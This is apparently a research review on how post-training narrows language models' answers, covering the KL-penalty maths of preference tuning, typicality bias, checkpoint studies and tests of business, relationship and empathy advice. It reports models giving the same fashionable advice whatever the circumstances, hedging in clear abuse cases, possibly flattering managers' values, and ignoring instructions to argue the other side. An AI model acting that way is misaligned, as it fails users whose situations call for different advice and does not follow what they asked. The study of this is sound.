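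Post-training can also pass habits from one model to another, because developers often fine-tune models on answers that other models wrote. OLMo 3, for example, was fine-tuned partly on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 and the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Parikh found a possible case of this in OLMo 3.1 32B. When asked to pick a word, the base version never gave "serendipity" in 199 answers, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but in some of them a simulated tool returns random words, and "serendipity" is the word it returns most often. The link is only a correlation, and two smaller models never gave the word at any stage.

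### How preference tuning changes the odds

In preference tuning, developers want the model to give answers that people like, without drifting so far from the starting model that it finds strange text that happens to score well. A common method rewards good answers and charges a penalty for departing from the starting model. Let p(y) be the starting probability of answer y, r(y) its reward and q(y) its new probability. Training then tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

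Σ q(y) r(y) − b Σ q(y) ln[q(y)/p(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if the probabilities match the starting ones and grows as they move away. The number b sets the weight of this penalty.

At the best possible q, moving a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain. Adding a little probability to answer y changes the total at the rate r(y) − b ln[q(y)/p(y)] − b, so this rate has to be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

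q(y) ∝ p(y) exp(r(y)/b)

where ∝ means "proportional to", since the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. For any two answers A and B,

q(A)/q(B) = p(A)/p(B) × exp([r(A) − r(B)]/b)

Suppose the two answers start out equally likely and A's reward is 0.1 higher. With b = 0.05, the odds in favour of A are multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4, so A ends up with 88% of the probability. With b = 0.01, the multiplier is about 22,000 and B practically disappears. With b = 1, it is only 1.1. The starting odds matter too. If A starts at 99% and B at 1%, then at b = 0.05 B's reward must be 0.23 higher than A's for the two to end up equally likely.

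The rewards usually come from people choosing the better of two answers. In the standard method, the gap between two answers' rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports b = 0.1 for two open chatbots, Zephyr and Tülu 3. With that value, the formula multiplies the odds of A over B by about 58. If the two answers were equally likely before training, A ends up at 98% and B at 2%, although 40% of raters preferred B. If those 40% had different needs from the majority, the model now rarely gives the answer that suited them. Dhingra cites several studies to support the claim that averaging over people's preferences produces models that do not differentiate between users.

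GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed penalised training of this kind in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. In Parikh's summary, common settings make the ideal outcome a distribution with a single peak. The formula shows two ways this can happen. If b is small, a slightly higher reward makes an answer far more likely than the others. And if several answers get exactly the same reward, as all correct solutions to a maths problem might, a solution that started 50 times as likely as another stays 50 times as likely, because the objective does not reward variety. Even a model that reached its target perfectly would therefore have the peak. If b is large enough, however, the target stays close to the starting model and keeps that model's variety.

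### When raters favour familiar text

Answers with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities, so the formula alone does not explain why one of several equally good answers would become even more likely than the others. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) proposes an explanation called typicality bias, the tendency of raters to favour text that seems familiar even when it is no better. The paper also offers a prompt for recovering variety.

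To add this to the formula, let ln p(y) stand for how familiar an answer is, and split the reward into quality u(y) and a bonus for familiarity with weight a:

r(y) = u(y) + a ln p(y)

Since exp[(a/b) ln p(y)] equals p(y) raised to the power a/b, the result becomes

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + a/b) × exp(u(y)/b)

For equally good answers, the probability after training is proportional to the starting probability raised to a power above 1. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, the power is 5. Suppose three equally good answers start with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Their fifth powers are 0.01024, 0.00243 and 0.00243, and dividing each by the total gives 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16. The first answer's lead grows from 10 percentage points to 52, although the raters saw no difference in quality. The order of the answers never changes. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 has the same effect, but on single words instead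 of whole answers.

Liu reports that Zhang and colleagues saw a measure of diversity fall from 20.8% to 10.8% after preference tuning. Typicality bias predicts such a fall, but other biases in the rewards could also cause it. Typicality bias in preference tuning also can't be the whole explanation, because Parikh found that supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 3.1 32B increased the favourite answer's lead, without changing the ranking, before any preference tuning.

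### What happens to differences between situations

The same arithmetic applies when the starting shares depend on the situation. In the earlier example, a model advises two equally common kinds of firm either to differentiate or to compete on cost. The figures below show what happens if tuning raises that model's probabilities to the power 5. They are calculated from this simplified model, and nobody has measured them in a real chatbot.

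| | "Differentiate" before tuning (first kind, second kind) | After tuning | Responsiveness before | Responsiveness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer leads for both kinds | 0.90, 0.70 | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.05 bits | 0.01 bits |
| A different answer leads for each kind | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.03 bits | 0.48 bits |

In the first row, the model originally gave the less common advice to the second kind of firm three times as often as to the first. After tuning, it gives both the same advice almost every time. In the second row, the starting difference between the firms is no larger, but the most likely answer differs between them, so tuning turns a slight leaning into clear and opposite recommendations. After this kind of sharpening, a user who adds a fact that makes another answer somewhat more likely may see no change, while a fact that makes another answer the most likely will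 change the advice sharply.

Raters can counteract this by giving more reward to answers that suit the situation, but the extra reward may have to be large. Suppose cost-cutting is the better advice for the second kind of firm in the first row, and raters give it 0.1 more reward, again with b = 0.05. Without typicality bias, the probability of "differentiate" falls from 0.70 to 0.24, so cost-cutting becomes the more likely answer. With typicality bias at the power of 5, "differentiate" still has a probability of 0.90. Cost-cutting would need a total advantage of about 0.21 in reward to become equally likely.

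Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, measured something close to this loss. They took ten human reviews from Goodreads for each of 742 books and had models write up to ten reviews of each. A classifier scored every review from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and they averaged the scores for each book.

| Who wrote the reviews | Books with an average score above 0.95 |
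|---|---|
| People on Goodreads | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, made from Llama 2 by supervised fine-tuning | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat, which also had preference tuning | 82.1% |

The average scores of people's reviews ranged across the whole scale from book to book, and the base model wrote nearly the same share of glowing reviews as people did. Llama 2 Chat's reviews varied much less in how positive they were from one book to another. When the prompt asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for a personalised review, every book averaged above 0.95. Typicality bias may not be the reason, because raters may have rewarded a positive tone. Different teams trained Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, so the gap between them may not be due to preference tuning alone.

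*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, an early form of preference tuning, improved models' performance on unfamiliar inputs but reduced the variety of their output. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) notes that this loss appeared both among answers to the same input and across answers to different inputs. The loss across different inputs is what one would expect if differences between situations were disappearing from the answers.

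### Which stage removes the variety

Some developers now publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved after each stage of training, so researchers can follow a single model through training. Five studies did this in 2026 and reached different conclusions, partly because they counted different things.

| Study | Task | What the researchers measured | Where they place the main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
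| Parikh | 96 one-word requests | Agreement with the most common answers of 105 models | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Fortier and colleagues | 100 open-ended questions | Embedding similarity among one model's answers | By the end of supervised fine-tuning |
| Samanta and colleagues | 15 random choices | Whether different openings still lead to different answers | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Liu | 200 factual questions | Whether ten answers share nearly the same text | Preference tuning |
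| Karouzos and colleagues | 15 tasks, from maths to fiction | Mainly embedding distance among one model's answers | Depends on the training data |

Of the five, only Parikh's measures agreement with other companies' models. The next table shows the percentage of each checkpoint's answers that matched the most common answer among his 105 models.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After training on checkable problems |
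|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for the most narrowing in all three. Part of this narrowing comes from the model learning to answer at all, because a base model often continues a request with something that isn't an answer. The probabilities that Parikh looked up directly avoid that problem and show a smaller change.

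Fortier and colleagues found that similarity on the 100 Infinity-Chat questions was already high after supervised fine-tuning. It was 0.79 and 0.81 in the two OLMo 3 models, and the later stages added only 0.03 to 0.04. Questions that produced the most uniform answers after one stage tended to do so after the next, with rank correlations of at least 0.87.

Fortier and colleagues' case is weaker for Tülu 3. After supervised fine-tuning, similarity was 0.71 in the smaller model and 0.73 in the larger, and preference tuning raised both to about 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers with different ideas, so Tülu 3's answers may still have been quite varied before preference tuning. The comparison is rough because the embedding models may differ. Fortier and colleagues left base models out of this test, so the test can't measure how much supervised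 fine-tuning raised similarity.

Samanta and colleagues found that after supervised fine-tuning, the 100 openings that had produced very different choices from the base model all led to nearly the same spread of answers. That spread closely resembled one the base model had already produced after a particular opening. Preference tuning and later training then moved more probability onto the main options in that spread. Over all of post-training, including supervised fine-tuning, the combined share of those options rose to about 1.4 times its base-model level for OLMo 2 and 1.3 times for Tülu 3.

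A model is right to ignore the opening when it rolls a die, and its fault is that it picks some numbers too often. The result still shows that supervised fine-tuning can make a model much less sensitive to the text around a request, but it leaves open whether the model also becomes less sensitive to facts that matter.

The claim that fine-tuning selects a spread already present in the base model is harder to assess, because the researchers identified the matching opening afterwards, by searching 100 candidates for the one closest to the fine-tuned model. They also found a match for Tülu 3 in the base version of OLMo 2, an unrelated model, which is good evidence that different base models contain similar preferences. But they chose this match the same way, so nobody has yet predicted from a base model which preferences fine-tuning will select. The search found no match for two tasks that were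 more open-ended, naming a colour and giving a one-word metaphor for time.

Liu reached the opposite conclusion about which training stage narrows the answers. He asked each checkpoint 200 questions, ten times each, from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. He then grouped answers that shared enough two-character sequences and counted the questions whose ten answers all fell into one group.

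| Zephyr's training | Questions with a single group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| After preference tuning | 4.0% | 8.01 |

The first column suggests that preference tuning narrows the answers more than supervised fine-tuning does, but the difference between 1.5% and 4.0% is only five questions. The second column shows almost equal losses at the two stages. Liu's better evidence is that the model's uncertainty about each next word fell from 1.70 to 1.52 bits in supervised fine-tuning and then to 1.12 in preference tuning.

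The measure also tends to place the narrowing late in training, because ten answers can express one idea in different words long before their text becomes nearly identical. On the full set of 790 questions, answers from a chatbot version of Qwen3 formed a single group for 40% of questions when compared by shared characters, but for 79% when compared by embedding similarity. Since these questions have correct answers, agreement is often desirable. Liu's concern was that software often detects a model's mistakes by checking whether repeated answers disagree, which fails when the model repeats the same mistake every time.

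Tülu 3 was preference-tuned with the same penalty weight as Zephyr, but its answers fell into a single group on only one of 200 questions. It averaged 9.31 groups per question, close to the base model's 9.46. The formula describes the training target for a given set of rewards, but how far a real model moves also depends on the preference data and the rest of the training recipe.

### The part played by the training data

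Karouzos and colleagues come closest to explaining why the studies disagree. They compared three ways of training the same base model, OLMo 3 7B. The Think version learned to write out its reasoning from about 2.3 million examples generated by two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on 2.2 million examples that came from a wider range of sources and left out the reasoning. Six RL-Zero models skipped supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on set tasks. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity, measured by embedding distance, remained on average across the 15 tasks.

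| Route | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | 93% |

The Think model lost variety in its answers mainly during supervised fine-tuning, while the Instruct model also lost a good deal during preference tuning. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to how varied each model's answers still were when preference tuning began. If a model already gives nearly the same answer every time, the preferred and rejected answers are so alike that training on them changes little, whereas a model that still gives a range of answers loses the less favoured ones.

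The Instruct result also shows that supervised fine-tuning does not always narrow a model's answers. The second round of fine-tuning raised diversity from 38% of the original level to 62%. The researchers credit its broader mix of sources. That is plausible, but the two rounds' examples also differed in other ways, and nobody has yet varied the number of sources while keeping everything else fixed.

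On a story-writing task, training raised the Think model's diversity in wording from 0.23 to 0.80 but lowered its diversity in meaning from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting only repeated words and phrases would have hidden the narrowing in meaning and made the stories look more varied after training.

### Whether fine-tuning creates favourites or reveals them

If supervised fine-tuning only brings out preferences that pretraining created, changing the fine-tuning examples may not make answers much more varied. Fortier and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.1's base model on a small set of instructions and answers. They added 30 metaphors to teach the format, none of which used the five test topics or the images that models usually choose for them. The trained model still clearly favoured certain images for most topics, and the most common image made up 39% of answers on average. The model could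 not have copied these images from the fine-tuning examples.

Next they added one metaphor for each test topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the image that was already the model's most common, that image's average share rose from 39% to 69%. When it used the sixth most common image, that image's share reached only 1% to 12%, depending on the topic. They also tried food images, such as "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". After training on one such example, the model never used the food image, even when given the same instruction as in training.

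From this they conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a favourite but not introduce one. The second claim is too strong, because in their own follow-up the model learned to use the sandwich metaphor when it was repeated five to seven times in the training set. The river metaphor needed only one example, so existing preferences make an answer easier to learn but do not set a fixed limit. Commercial fine-tuning sets contain millions of examples and can repeat a pattern far more than seven times. Such repetition may explain the rise of "serendipity" after fine-tuning.

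Fortier and colleagues also argue that convergence will be hard to remove by changing post-training alone. The evidence from finished models is more encouraging, because two of them gained diversity without a new round of pretraining. The Instruct version of OLMo 3 regained much of its lost diversity in fine-tuning, and DeepSeek's V3.2 gave far more varied one-word answers than an earlier model built on the same pretrained base.

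### How much of the lost variety was worth keeping

Some of the variety in a base model's answers comes from mistakes. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, OLMo 3's base model was right 56% of the time and the Think model 93%. Wrong answers differ from one another and from the right one, so removing them makes the answers more alike. To separate this effect from a real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. On the maths tasks, 57% to 64% of the loss of diversity remained, and on a test of following precise instructions, 83% did. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% remained, which means nearly all the lost variety there had come from errors.

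The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but they were right only 50% to 61% of the time on GSM8K. The trade-off between quality and diversity is clearest in fiction, where training has no wrong answers to remove. A language model acting as judge preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but those stories were 63% less diverse in meaning. Wu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in programming. GPT-4 and Claude 3 solved problems correctly more than twice as often as the human programmers in their data, but used a narrower range of methods.

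Karouzos and colleagues conclude that users cannot restore the lost diversity with changes at the time of use alone. They tested one such change, stopping the Think models from writing out their reasoning. This made the answers less accurate and left diversity almost unchanged on nearly every task, which is good evidence that the reasoning format did not cause the loss. But they did not ask the models for several different answers or give them new facts about the situation, so their experiment does not show whether a better prompt would help.

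## The same advice for different situations

A model's fixed preferences matter most when people ask it for advice, because the most common recommendation may be wrong for them. To test whether a model takes circumstances into account, researchers have to change the circumstances and see whether the advice changes. Romasanta and colleagues did this with business strategy. They concluded that models recommend whatever is fashionable in management, largely regardless of the company's circumstances, and that better prompting will not fix this tendency, which they named "trendslop".

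### Seven business choices

The researchers put seven either-or choices to seven leading models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and ran each choice 50 times per model. One choice was whether a company should differentiate its product or compete on cost, which the researchers called commoditization. Another was whether to use AI to automate jobs or to help workers do more (augmentation). The other five set the long term against the short term, exploring new fields against exploiting existing strengths, centralised against decentralised control, competition against collaboration, and radical against incremental change.

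Rogelberg (2026) explains in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* that the test was based on the prediction that models would give a mixture of answers if they weighed the details of each case. Instead, the seven models usually chose the same side. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary of the results, nearly all of them recommended differentiation and augmentation. They also favoured long-term options, even where a company's survival might depend on short-term measures. Their answers differed noticeably only on exploration, which ChatGPT tended to favour, while other models leaned towards exploiting existing strengths.

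Romasanta and colleagues trace these leanings to the text that models learn from, in which words such as "augmentation" have pleasant associations and "commoditization" has unpleasant ones. That is plausible, but it raises a doubt about the test. Commoditization usually happens to a company when customers stop seeing any difference between its product and a rival's, and few managers would choose it. The strategy theorist Michael Porter called the deliberate version "cost leadership", which sounds more respectable. Testing the same choice under both names would show how much the models' answers depended on the word rather than the strategy.

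When ChatGPT did not have to choose, it sometimes recommended both options. The University of Duisburg-Essen calls this the hybrid trap, because a company that tries to be both distinctive and cheap may end up with unclear priorities. The warning fits some choices better than others. Most companies have to plan for both this year and the next ten, and a company can automate its invoices while giving its engineers better tools. A combined answer may be sound in those cases, but it doesn't help a manager who needs to know which side should get the money. If every company gets the combined answer, the advice is also just as uniform as a one-sided answer would be.

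### What moved ChatGPT's answers

The main comparison shows that models agree with one another about general business questions. The evidence on a separate question, whether they ignore the facts of a case, comes from two follow-ups with ChatGPT, each with more than 15,000 trials.

In one follow-up, Romasanta and colleagues reworded the question, asked for pros and cons, and swapped the order of the options. The answers moved by less than 2% for two of the seven choices and by 22% for the other five. Most of the larger shift came from the order of the options, which accounted for 19%.

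In the other, they added a description of the company, which might be a start-up or a conglomerate. This moved the answers by 11% on average, sometimes towards the fashionable option and sometimes away from it.

The order of the two options seems to have mattered at least as much as the company, even though it has no bearing on which option is better. The effect of order averages about 14% across all seven choices, assuming it was close to zero for the two that hardly moved. Other researchers have found the same weakness. In an experiment described by Columbia Business School, AI tools chose the first option listed in 63% of 5,447 prompts, while an unbiased model would have chosen it half the time.

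Those researchers nearly eliminated the bias towards the first option by combining the answers to several randomised prompts. A manager could do the same, but the model would still prefer fashionable strategies. If it recommends differentiation 99% of the time when that option comes first and 80% when it comes second, averaging the two removes the effect of order but still gives about 90%, so nearly every company gets the same recommendation.

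The size of the 11% effect of context is hard to judge because the figure could mean 11 percentage points or 11% of the original value. If a model tells 10% of companies to compete on cost, a fuller description would raise that share to 21% under the first reading, more than doubling it, but only to 11.1% under the second, a barely noticeable change.

The average also doesn't show how the changes were distributed. A model would average 11 points if its answers shifted by 11 points whatever the description said, or if they stayed the same for seven descriptions out of eight and shifted by 88 points on the eighth. The first model is barely responsive, but the second could be an excellent adviser if the eighth description contained a fact that settled the question. Results for each description would distinguish them, but the experiment was reported in a Harvard Business Review magazine article,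 and no full paper with the prompts, descriptions and detailed results seems to be public.

### What the right advice would have been

To decide whether a company should compete on cost, it helps to know whether its customers choose mainly on price and whether it can produce more cheaply than its rivals. Knowing only that it is a start-up is not enough, since a start-up might be a budget airline or a maker of luxury watches. To decide between the long and the short term, it helps to know how soon the company will run out of cash.

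If the descriptions left out facts like these, ChatGPT was right to change its advice only slightly, and the experiment shows little about what would happen when a user supplied them. But the small change is a serious fault if the descriptions included them. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's summary, the descriptions were detailed, but they may still have left out the facts that mattered.

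A better test would use pairs of descriptions that differ in one decisive fact. A company might have enough cash for three years in one version and for six weeks in the other, with the same products and staff in both. Researchers could tell that an adviser who recommended long-term investment in both cases was ignoring something important, even if they didn't know the ideal strategy. Ross and Lo's study of investors used similar reasoning.

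Without such pairs, the experiment has no standard for good advice. Uniform advice may even be the best a model can give when it knows little about the company. Only one company in a market can have the lowest costs, so differentiation may well suit most companies. If it is right for 80% of them, a model that always recommends it is right 80% of the time. A model that recommends it to a random 80% of companies, and competing on cost to the rest, is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so adding variety without information makes the advice worse. The uniform answer is wrong for the 20% that should have competed on cost, but the model needs relevant facts to identify them.

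Romasanta and colleagues also did not compare the models with people. Managers and consultants read much of the same business writing and may have the same leanings. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) did make a human comparison, using evidence from a start-up accelerator and a start-up competition. It found that the models of the time could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. That finding is compatible with trendslop, because a hundred plans can each be competent and still all recommend the same thing.

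### Company facts that did change the advice

A published reply, *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, reports a small replication in which context strongly affected the models' advice. Its author registered the plan in advance and put four strategic choices to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using three versions of the prompt: a generic one, one with specific facts about the organisation, and one that told the model which side to argue for. With the specific facts, GPT-4o reversed its advice completely. It also became more decisive, with the share of answers classed as direct rising from 72% to 98%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about as sensitive to context.

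One person designed the pilot, which had only 240 runs across two models, or ten for each combination of model, choice and prompt if evenly divided. It therefore cannot overturn an experiment with thousands of trials. A reversal would also be unsurprising if the facts pointed plainly to the unfashionable option. But a manager whose company was in that position could supply such facts. If those facts reliably reverse the advice, the fashionable strategy is a default that a user can override, and the claim that "better prompting will not fix it" is too strong.

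The two results may not conflict. The last section's arithmetic showed that a strongly sharpened model can keep giving the same answer when a fact makes another answer somewhat more likely, then switch abruptly when a fact makes that other answer the most likely. The pilot's author also suspects a threshold. A general description of a start-up might not be enough to change the advice, while a specific account of the company's finances might be. Nobody has tested this by adding facts of increasing weight to the same case.

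Romasanta and colleagues recommend asking the model for strong arguments in favour of the less fashionable option. The third version of the prompt gave a similar instruction, which GPT-4o failed to follow in 27.5% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 75%. The two models differed most on collaboration and competition, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept recommending collaborative approaches even when explicitly told to argue for aggressive competition. How well the remedy works may therefore depend on the model and the strategy.

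A company's culture can change the answers too. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) asked models whether social responsibility is compatible with profit. Agreement was highest when the company had a cooperative, family-like "clan" culture and lowest when it had a competitive, results-driven "market" culture. Culture had especially striking effects on questions about choosing between the long and short term, where Romasanta and colleagues found that models leaned strongly the same way.

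Those changes show that models respond to context, but they may not make the advice better. A description of a company's culture mostly shows what its managers already value. A model that recommends quick results to a company that prizes them may have found a strategy the staff can carry out, or it may just be agreeing with the managers. To tell good adjustment from flattery, a researcher would have to test models on companies whose culture favours one strategy but whose finances call for another.

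### Relationship advice

For personal problems, unlike business strategy, online forums provide a large record of what people advise in each case. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) used posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit community where people describe their relationships and strangers vote on the replies. The study gave each of four inexpensive models the text of 11,565 posts with no further instructions, and compared the model's advice with each post's highest-voted comment of reasonable length.

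The models often identified the same problems as the commenters, and used terms such as "toxic", "gaslighting" and "red flag" at similar rates. But they advised people to act on those problems much less often. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling behaviour and told her to start making an exit plan, while GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

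To measure this over thousands of posts, van Nuenen counted "leave" words, such as "break up", "divorce" and "run", and "stay" words, such as "communicate", "forgive" and "couples therapy". The leave ratio is the number of leave words divided by the total of both. He calculated it for all the posts and for the 153 clearest cases, where at least 70% of the qualifying human comments used leave-oriented language. Many of these cases involved abuse, infidelity or threats to someone's safety.

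| Source of the advice | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, clearest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Top-voted comments | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

On the clearest cases, the four models average 0.46, about half the human figure. This ratio measures wording, not the share of answers that recommend leaving. An answer that discusses several possibilities will score lower than a two-line instruction to leave, even if it ends with the same recommendation. Two people who read 50 pairs of answers confirmed the direction of the difference, but its size is less certain. In all 20 pairs where both readers saw a clear difference, they agreed about which answer favoured leaving more.

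In van Nuenen's figures, every model's ratio was 0.14 to 0.20 higher on the clearest cases than on posts in general, while the commenters' ratio rose by 0.29. The models' advice therefore responded to the situation roughly half to two-thirds as much as the human advice, and from a lower starting point. Van Nuenen argues that the models limit how directive they are, however clear the situation is, and that safety training is the most plausible cause. His figures support the weaker claim that the models adjust their advice less than the commenters do.

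His main evidence for a ceiling is that the gap between people and models widens as the commenters agree more, from 0.17 on posts where at least half the comments favour leaving to 0.34 where at least 80% do. (His figure of 0.30 at the 70% level is the gap for Gemini, the closest model. The average gap for all four models would be 0.41.) But he selected these posts for leave-oriented language in their comments, and the top comment is usually one of those comments. Stricter selection therefore raises the human ratio automatically, but nothing in the procedure does the same for the models' ratio.

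Another of his comparisons avoids this problem because it selects posts by the models' topic labels, not by what people had written. All four models labelled the situation harmful in 891 posts. On these posts, the leave ratio was 0.64 for the top comments and 0.39 for the models, a gap of 0.25. Even in situations they had labelled harmful, the models recommended leaving someone far less often than the commenters did, but by this measure the gap was no wider than the average of 0.28 across all posts.

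The models also used the language of therapy more evenly across topics than human commenters did. Commenters used words such as "boundaries", "healing" and "self-worth" for some topics and hardly at all for others. When one person asked how to split the rent with a partner who earned more, the top comment suggested splitting it in proportion to income, while a model's answer referred to honouring one's own boundaries around financial security. Van Nuenen measured how much the use of these words varied across topics by dividing the standard deviation by the average, which gave 0.99 for the commenters and 0.39 for the models.

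Part of that contrast comes from the models' higher average, about 7.5 therapy words per 1,000 tokens versus 2.4 for the commenters. Multiplying each group's relative variation by its average gives a standard deviation of roughly 2.9 for the models and 2.4 for the commenters. The models' use of therapy language seems to have varied between topics about as much as people's did, but it never came near zero, even in answers to practical questions about rent.

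To test whether a prompt could change the models' style, Van Nuenen also told them to answer 500 posts as a commenter in the forum would. This closed 48% of the gap in hedging and 38% of the gap in recommending that people leave. DeepSeek in particular began to write blunt replies like those on the forum, while GPT-4.1-nano kept hedging. But the instruction widened another gap by 77%. The top comments contained about five phrases that encouraged action, such as "you can leave", for every one that offered sympathy or affirmed the person's worth, such as "you deserve better", while the models' usual answers contained about one for every four. The models' reluctance is therefore partly a default that a one-sentence instruction can change, at least in some models.

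The forum is a poor guide to how directive good advice should be. Its voting system rewards blunt and confident replies, so the top comments are probably more extreme than a friend's or counsellor's advice. Commenters read only one side of the story and cannot check whether the person can afford to leave or has a safe place to go. They also agree most readily when a post fits a familiar pattern. For example, controlling behaviour was the topic of 28% of the clearest cases but only 8% of all posts. "Leave" is the forum's own stock answer, and commenters may be so certain of it partly out of habit.

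The models were low-cost and may not represent the best available. The paper calls its DeepSeek model v3.2 but lists the identifier of the older V3-0324, so it is unclear which one was tested. Parikh's one-word test found a large difference between the two. Van Nuenen did not test any Claude models as advisers.

### A template for sympathy

People in distress often want sympathy as much as a decision, and the models' replies to them are similar in structure. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) divides supportive messages into ten "tactics", including paraphrasing what the person said, validating their feelings, giving advice and asking questions.

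The first study compared 303 responses from three models with 290 by paid writers who had a background in psychology, all replying to the same 101 Reddit posts. Human readers marked which phrases used which tactic. The second study used 1,000 other posts and compared 2,962 responses from newer models in the same families with 1,000 popular Reddit comments. This time, a language model marked the tactics.

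Marking the tactics turns each response into a string of letters, which the researchers could search for patterns. Consider this reply to someone who has moved to a new city: "I'm so sorry. It sounds as if the move has left you isolated. Anyone would feel lonely after that. You could join a club. Many libraries keep a list." It expresses emotion (X), paraphrases (P), validates (V), advises (A) and informs (I), so its string is XPVAI. The models' most common opening had this form:

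X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

A question mark marks an optional element, and a plus sign means one or more of the bracketed tactics in any order. E stands for empowerment, such as telling people they will get through it. The reply about the move fits the pattern exactly, but a friend's reply such as "The same thing happened to me. Do you play football? Come along on Sunday" would not.

In the first study, this opening appeared in 88% to 92% of the models' responses and 61% of the human ones. A longer version of the template matched 83% to 90% of the models' responses and made up 81% to 92% of the text in those responses. The researchers had built the template from that same data, so the second study is a fairer test. There, the longer template matched 60% to 83% of new models' responses to new posts, which described a thousand different problems.

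The human writers varied more than the models and changed more with the setting. Among the paid writers, 17% mentioned a personal experience, compared with 68% of the Reddit commenters and none of the models in the first study. Across all ten tactics, the two human groups' habits had a correlation of 0.37, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 for older and newer models from the same family. The models' habits still changed somewhat between versions. For example, the share of OpenAI's responses that gave advice fell from 96% with GPT-4 Turbo to 55% with GPT-4o.

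In the first study, the tactics had nearly the same order of popularity among the models as among the paid writers, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models used the common tactics even more often than the writers did and some of the rare ones hardly at all, which is the pattern sharpening would produce.

Readers gave the three models in the first study average empathy ratings of 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71 for the paid writers. Each person who writes in sees only one reply, so a familiar structure may do them no harm if the content fits their problem. A doctor can likewise deliver bad news in the same careful order to every patient while giving them different diagnoses. Gueorguieva and colleagues measured the order of the tactics, so their results don't show whether the advice suited each person.

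The template helps explain why unresponsive advice is hard to spot. Between 95% and 100% of the models' responses paraphrased the person's account, which makes an answer sound personal even if the recommendation that follows would be the same for anyone. Romasanta and colleagues similarly warned managers that a model "can sound highly tailored to your situation" while steering them towards the usual few strategies. The models in the first study asked questions in only 1% to 11% of responses. A single written reply leaves little room for conversation, but a model cannot take account of a fact the person has left out unless it asks.

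### Everyday questions

*When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes a test in which Cody Collier collected 127,918 answers to everyday questions from 65 models developed by 30 companies. The models named *Man's Search for Meaning* 73% of the time when asked which book would change the user's life, and computer science 90% of the time when asked what to study. Of the answers that named somewhere to put $10,000, 98% recommended an index fund, which spreads money across a whole market.

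This is one person's work. Collier ran the models without the standing instructions and memory that a chatbot may have, so people using an app might see different answers. Neely reports that someone else recounted the published data and got slightly different figures but the same pattern.

The questions included almost no details about the person asking, so the answers show that the models converge, but not that a model would ignore someone's circumstances. Convergence also matters more for some questions than for others. An index fund is a sensible choice for many people's savings, though someone with expensive credit card debt would usually do better to pay it off. The 98% excludes answers that named no investment, and asking a stranger with $10,000 about their debts might have been the best reply. Recommending computer science to nearly everyone is more doubtful, since students have different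 strengths and those who follow the advice will compete for the same jobs.

Telling the models to avoid the obvious answer restored little variety, because they switched to the same second choice. Collier got different answers by giving the models either specific details about the user's situation or a random number to choose with. The random number can only spread people across the options, so the person with the credit card debt would be as likely as anyone else to be told to invest. The details at least give the model a basis for recommending paying off the debt.

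## Rewording the question and changing the sampling settings

Describing one's circumstances takes effort, and people don't always know which facts matter. It is easier to make the choice of each word more random or to ask for the same thing in different words. Either change might make the model's answers more varied, but is unlikely to make its advice fit the user better because it adds no information about them.

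### More randomness in each word

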